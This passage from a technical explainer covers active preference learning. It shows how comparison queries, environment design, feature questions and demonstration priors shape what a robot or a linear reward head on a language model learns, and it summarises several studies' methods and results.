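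### The information matrix

Write p for the probability of answer A under the logistic choice model. Answer A adds ln p to the logarithm of the posterior, and answer B adds ln(1 − p). Differentiating either one twice with respect to w gives the same result:

−p(1 − p)ψψᵀ

Here ψψᵀ is the square matrix with ψᵢψⱼ in row i and column j. This second derivative measures how sharply the posterior curves around its peak, and more curvature means a narrower posterior. Adding up the answers and dropping the minus sign gives the information matrix:

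M = Σ p(1 − p)ψψᵀ

If the prior is Gaussian with covariance C₀, the posterior is approximately Gaussian with covariance

C = (C₀⁻¹ + M)⁻¹

In the direction of a unit vector u, the answers contribute Σ p(1 − p)(u·ψ)². If no queried pair differs in that direction, every term is zero, and the prior uncertainty remains however many questions the person answers, provided the prior doesn't link u to other directions. Zhao and Jun use the same fact in a proof in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*. Adding any multiple of u to the true weights leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, but some multiples can reverse the preference within a pair that the person never saw.

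The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even choice, 0.09 if the person picks A 90% of the time, and 0.01 if they pick it 99% of the time. Lengthening ψ without changing its direction raises (u·ψ)² but also makes the answer more predictable, which lowers p(1 − p). The information peaks when the reward difference is about 2.4, where the person picks the better trajectory 92% of the time.

### Two weights and ten answers

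Suppose the coffee-carrying arm has to learn two weights, w₁ for distance from the laptop and w₂ for uprightness. Each weight has a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The person answers ten comparisons and is about equally likely to choose either trajectory in each, so p(1 − p) is about 0.25 for each comparison. The table gives the posterior standard deviations.

| Comparisons | w₁ | w₂ | w₁ + w₂ | w₁ − w₂ |
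|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Ten of (1, 0) | 0.53 | 1 | 1.13 | 1.13 |
| Ten of (1, 1) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 1.41 |
| Five of (1, 1), five of (1, −1) | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

With ψ = (1, 0), the answers add 10 × 0.25 = 2.5 to the precision of w₁ (one over its variance). The precision rises from 1 to 3.5 and the standard deviation falls to 1/√3.5, or about 0.53, but the robot learns nothing about w₂.

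With ψ = (1, 1), all four entries of M are 2.5. Adding the prior and inverting gives each weight a variance of 0.58 and the pair a covariance of −0.42. These comparisons determine the sum of the weights fairly well but leave their difference as uncertain as it was at the start. Replacing half of them with (1, −1) cancels the off-diagonal entries of M and lowers each weight's variance to 0.29, a standard deviation of 0.53.

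Both weights can reach 0.53 at once partly because (1, 1) and (1, −1) are longer than (1, 0). Five answers each to (1, 0) and (0, 1) would leave both weights at 0.67.

This makes it risky to interpret a learned weight on its own. If the ten answers to (1, 1) lead the robot to estimate the weights as (0.3, 0.3), the weights are equal only because the prior centred their difference on zero. Weights of (0.8, −0.2) would fit the answers equally well, so the estimate is not evidence that the person cares equally about the laptop and the cup. The robot can predict choices between trajectories that differ along (1, 1), where the variance of the reward difference is 0.33. For a pair with ψ = (1, −1), the variance is still 2, as it was before the first question. A designer who wants to interpret a weight therefore needs the whole covariance matrix, or at least the variance ψᵀCψ for the relevant trade-off.

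### What limits the feature differences

A query pool may contain few comparisons in the direction the robot needs to learn about. Suppose every ψ in the pool has the same length as (1, 1) and lies within 10° of it. Even if the robot always chooses a ψ that is the full 10° away, it needs about 166 near-even answers to learn the difference between the weights as precisely as it would from five answers to (1, −1).

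Pools like this arise naturally when features vary together. Merker and colleagues describe a kitchen in which a robot arm carries a knife past a stove and a cat. The arm's trajectories vary widely in where the knife points, so many comparisons concern its direction. But the arm has little room to move sideways, and few trajectories stay clear of both the stove and the cat. Comparisons from which the robot could learn to balance those two distances are therefore rare.

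The selection rule also affects which weights the comparisons determine. After ten answers to (1, 1), the weights are still uncertain along (1, −1), so information gain would strongly favour a pair in that direction if the pool contained one. Spreading out the comparisons in a batch helps because it covers directions that similar comparisons would leave uncertain. A penalty that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature pushes ψ towards the axes, so the answers give less information about trade-offs between features.

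*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) also restricts ψ. It builds each pair with all but one or two feature coordinates set to zero, on the hypothesis that people judge such pairs more reliably. Only pairs with two nonzero coordinates can reveal trade-offs between features.

### Choosing the environment too

Sometimes the robot's current environment makes the missing comparison physically impossible. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) lets the robot consider hypothetical changes to that environment. For each proposed map, the robot samples weights from the posterior, keeps a few that point in very different directions, and plans the best route for each. It then calculates the information gain of every pair of routes. Bayesian optimisation uses the results from earlier maps to propose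 new ones. The person then compares the most informative pair of routes found across all the maps.

In one test, ten simulated users taught a robot to cross a 15-by-15 grid of brick, gravel, sand and grass. The robot then planned routes on three maps it had not trained on. With the new method, which changes the map and plans for sampled weights, its routes fell short of the best reward by 0.7% on average, compared with 4.4% for a robot that chose from random trajectories by information gain. The benefit depended on combining the two steps. Planning for sampled weights without changing the map left a shortfall of 4.5%, and changing the map while planning only for the average weights left 4.8%. In a second test, on street routes, the new method reduced the shortfall from 0.33% to 0.01%.

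The random trajectories did fairly well because they didn't have to reach the goal, so their features could vary more. Tung and colleagues tested this further in 2026 by giving the competing methods random environments. Their method still did better in most cases, but random trajectories on random maps were competitive in the delivery task. At least in simulation, then, random sampling can produce a good spread of ψ, as careful search can.

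They then asked 25 people to answer six comparisons for each method and task. They told participants what to prefer, such as avoiding electronics or asphalt, to compare the learned rewards with known ones.

| Method | Median correlation, tabletop | Median correlation, delivery | Ease of choosing (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen environments | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random trajectories in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
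| Planning for the average weights | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

These correlations cover a grid of possible feature values, so they are lowered by errors in the weights that might not show up on a single map. The difference between the first two methods in the tabletop task was not statistically significant. Choosing the environments also takes computation, because the robot must plan several routes for every map it considers.

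### Asking which feature mattered

A follow-up question can provide information in a direction that the comparison itself misses. Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, asked people which of two driving trajectories they preferred and which feature was most responsible for that preference. In their model, the probability of naming feature f is proportional to

exp(β w_f |ψ_f|)

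With ψ = (1, 1) and β = 1, the person names the first feature with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w₁ − w₂))). This is also the probability of answer A to a comparison with ψ = (1, −1). If the person in the earlier example also named a feature after each of the ten comparisons, and these answers were split almost evenly between the two features, the standard deviation of each weight would fall from 0.76 to 0.41.

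The formula works only if the designer defines the features so that their weights are positive. Otherwise it predicts that the person is least likely to name a feature they strongly dislike. When Basu and colleagues estimated β from real answers, they used the absolute value of w_f ψ_f, which avoids this problem.

The driving task had seven features, so each question had 14 possible combined answers and could provide up to 3.8 bits instead of one bit. The robot used volume removal to choose from a pool of 7,000 questions, each showing two trajectories that were optimal for different plausible rewards. In simulations with 20 sets of true weights and up to 40 questions, adding the feature question brought the learned weights closer to the true ones and reduced regret, whether or not the simulated people made mistakes.

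In a small pilot with real users, people's comparisons were unexpectedly more reliable when the robot also asked about features, with an estimated β of 5.65 instead of 1.6. One reason may be that the robot picked pairs that differed in only a few features, which made them easier to compare. Most users also thought naming a feature helped them choose.

Basu and colleagues also let simulated people answer "I don't know" when the features contributed about equally. For one set of true weights, this raised the posterior probability of weights close to the truth from 0.6 to at least 0.8. But when the selection rule also accounted for "I don't know" answers, that probability fell to 0.23. They suspect that volume removal interacts badly with this more realistic model of the person.

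In the main study, ten drivers answered 20 questions of each type and then watched the resulting cars in ten new scenes. They chose the car trained with feature questions 74% of the time. Both types used the same number of trajectory pairs but not necessarily the same amount of work, since 20 combined questions can require 40 answers. The method also needs features that people can understand, which would rule out most features that a neural network learns.

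### Demonstrations as a prior

Instead of asking for more with each comparison, a robot can begin with a better prior. A demonstration implicitly compares one trajectory with everything else the person could have done, so it can provide information in many directions at once. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, used demonstrations to form a rough distribution over the weights and then refined it with comparisons. Their starting distribution is

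p(w | demonstrations) ∝ exp(β w·Φ) p(w)

where Φ is the total of the features over all demonstrations.

This formula omits a normalizing sum that depends on w. The probability of choosing a trajectory should be its exponential divided by the sum of the exponentials for all possible trajectories. Suppose the arm can produce only two trajectories, with features (10, 5) and (9, 6), and the person demonstrates the second. This choice suggests that w₂ is greater than w₁. But the formula pulls the weights towards (9, 6), where w₁ is greater than w₂ and the first trajectory would have been better. Including the sum would turn the demonstration into an ordinary comparison with ψ = (−1, 1).

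The approximation still helped in simulation. With one demonstration and ten volume-removal comparisons, the robot reached an alignment that, without the demonstration, took 30 comparisons in driving, 35 in landing a spacecraft and 20 in reaching with a Fetch arm. These averages come from only eight runs per condition.

More demonstrations did not always help. Three were better than one for the spacecraft and, early on, for driving, but worse for the Fetch arm. Palan and colleagues attribute this to low-quality demonstrations, which can concentrate the prior on the wrong weights. However, a planner produced these demonstrations by optimising the true reward, so human clumsiness was not the cause. The missing sum might also have contributed, because each extra demonstration increases its effect.

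They also included the demonstration in the questions. The person ranks it alongside two new trajectories, and the top-ranked trajectory replaces it in the next round. This gives the person at least one reasonable option, even if the search for new trajectories goes badly. Including the demonstration improved learning most when the original demonstration was poor.

Fifteen people trained a real Fetch arm twice, once with one demonstration and 15 volume-removal comparisons, and once with five demonstrations alone. They judged that the arm did the task better with the combined method (p = 0.02). The arm trained only on demonstrations often did not try to reach the goal, because it had learned too large a weight for avoiding the obstacle. This weight did no harm in the training scene but stopped the arm when the obstacle was closer. Participants did not find the combined method easier, partly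 because they had to wait about 45 seconds for each question.

*Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*, the journal version of this work, argues that demonstrations should always come before comparisons. A demonstration provides the same information whenever the person gives it, but the robot can choose better questions once it has seen one. The proof is sound for a single question, but for several it assumes that questions chosen greedily after the demonstration provide at least as much total information as any questions chosen without it. Greedy choice does not guarantee this. In 100 simulated runs on each of four tasks, starting with the demonstration gave consistently higher alignment, but the differences were small.

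### Correcting what demonstrations taught badly

A demonstration can give the robot a narrow prior centered on the wrong value for a weight. If the prior's standard deviation is 0.2, its precision is 25. A near-even comparison in which the corresponding feature differs by one unit adds only 0.25 to that precision, so it would take 100 such answers to match the prior's influence. Selecting queries by information gain makes this worse because it favors comparisons that reduce uncertainty, and the prior leaves little uncertainty about this weight.

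Merker and colleagues address this in their October 2026 method. People teaching a robot can attend to only a few things at once, so they may keep a cup away from a laptop but forget about the person nearby. An earlier method by the same group uses patterns of variance in the demonstrations to identify features that a person taught poorly. A language model separately judges which features are irrelevant to the task. The new method fits a Gaussian to the posterior from the demonstrations and edits it in three ways:

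- For well-taught features, it keeps the learned mean and covariance.
- For poorly taught features, it sets the precision to zero, so the prior is flat within the allowed range of weights.
- For irrelevant features, it pulls the weights towards zero, more strongly if more of the language model's ten votes call the feature irrelevant.

The robot then chooses comparisons by ordinary information gain. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the poorly taught features, so the robot selects trajectories that differ in those features.

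They tested this with simulated people in two scenes, one with a coffee cup and one with a utensil near a stove. Each scene had four relevant features and four distractors, and the robot started with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features. They measured performance as the true reward of the 20 test trajectories the robot ranked highest, scaled by the range of rewards in the test set.

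Across all 20 combinations of scene and neglected features, the edited prior beat the standard method by an average of 13.0% after five comparisons and 11.3% after ten. The largest advantage was 30.8%, after four comparisons in the stove scene, when the demonstrations neglected both the distance to the person and the direction of the utensil. The averages are a better guide to what a designer could expect.

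Merker and colleagues also tried keeping the original prior and choosing questions only for their information about the neglected features. The robot learned faster with the edited prior, which suggests that removing wrong beliefs mattered more than focusing the questions on those features. Fitting a Gaussian without editing it did worse than the standard method. Editing the prior depends on correctly identifying the neglected features, because flattening the prior for a well-taught feature discards good information and leaves the robot worse off at the start.

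The second part of the method is an explanation, in which the robot tells the person before the comparisons which feature it is uncertain about and asks them to focus on it. The robot interprets the answers as if they depended only on that feature. This is similar to asking ten questions with ψ = (1, 0), since the answers give no information about how the feature trades off against others. In simulations with one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but performance later declined. The neglected feature's weight kept growing, and because the length of w cannot exceed 1, the well-taught weights had to shrink.

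Twelve people then tried the original and edited priors, each with and without an explanation. They answered ten comparisons for each of two coffee-carrying tasks. Editing the prior and adding an explanation each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). Their separate benefits were similar, and combining them worked best. Explanations also reduced the average workload rating from about 25 to 17 out of 100, but participants did not significantly prefer them, and some wanted to weigh all the features themselves.

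The study tested only the questions. A simulated teacher provided the flawed demonstrations, the researchers told the robot which feature was neglected, and participants received a list of objectives. In a separate demonstration on a real Franka arm, with simulated answers, the initial teaching had neglected the distance to the cat. The arm carried a knife closer to the cat under the standard method but kept it away when using the edited prior.

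### Linear rewards for language models

The same mathematics applies to comparisons of text. A language model converts a prompt and a response into a list of numbers called an embedding. If the language model stays fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers, known as a linear reward head, then ψ is the difference between the embeddings of two responses. People can't interpret the individual weights, so the goal is to learn a reward that ranks the responses correctly.

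Zhao and Jun therefore aim to predict the preferred response in every pair in a pool, using as few answers as possible. Their February 2026 design decides what share of the questions to spend on each pair. It minimises the largest value, over all pairs, of

√(ψᵀM⁻¹ψ) / |w·ψ|

The numerator measures the uncertainty about the reward difference, and the denominator is the size of the true difference. Unlike D-optimal design, this criterion accounts for whether a pair's answer is already clear. Because the robot doesn't know w, the algorithm estimates it in rounds and drops pairs as their answers become clear. The proof requires questions chosen independently of earlier answers, so the algorithm has to repeat all the questions from its main rounds at the end.

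Zhao and Jun also offer a simpler greedy rule, which picks the pair with the highest value of

width of the confidence interval on each side − |estimated reward difference|

Suppose the estimate for one pair is 3 ± 2 and for another 0.3 ± 0.8. The first is more uncertain but clearly positive, and it scores 2 − 3 = −1. The second could be positive or negative and scores 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the rule selects it. In a special case with d separate weights, all equal to 1 except for one small weight ε, this rule requires on the order of d + 1/ε² answers, ignoring logarithmic factors. A rule based only on uncertainty requires on the order of d/ε². For ten weights and ε = 0.1, that is 110 answers compared with 1,000, before constant factors.

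They tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's dataset of human preferences for helpful and harmless responses, with embeddings from Google's Gemma 2 model. The five baselines were random choice, uncertainty sampling, selective sampling (which takes the first sufficiently uncertain pair in a shuffled list), D-optimal design, and APO, which picks the pair with the most uncertain reward difference. Each method chose 50 pairs at a time, and the results are averages over 50 runs. The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences most accurately. Uncertainty sampling nearly caught up after a slow start. D-optimal design started well but later stalled.

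Another test used the learned rewards to pick the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule did better than every baseline, but its advantage over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

A synthetic test of the full design gives the clearest example of how a selection rule can neglect some directions. The pool had 100 pairs in 15 dimensions. Sixty had large reward differences and varied in many directions. The other 40 had small differences and, apart from their component along the true weights, all varied along a single line. Zhao and Jun counted the pairs whose estimated reward difference exceeded its uncertainty, a measure close to what their design optimises. Their design did best after both 10,048 and 20,000 answers, and uncertainty sampling did far worse than every other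 method. Uncertainty sampling kept selecting the 40 pairs with small differences, so the answers gave little information about the other directions and left the estimates for many of the other 60 pairs uncertain.
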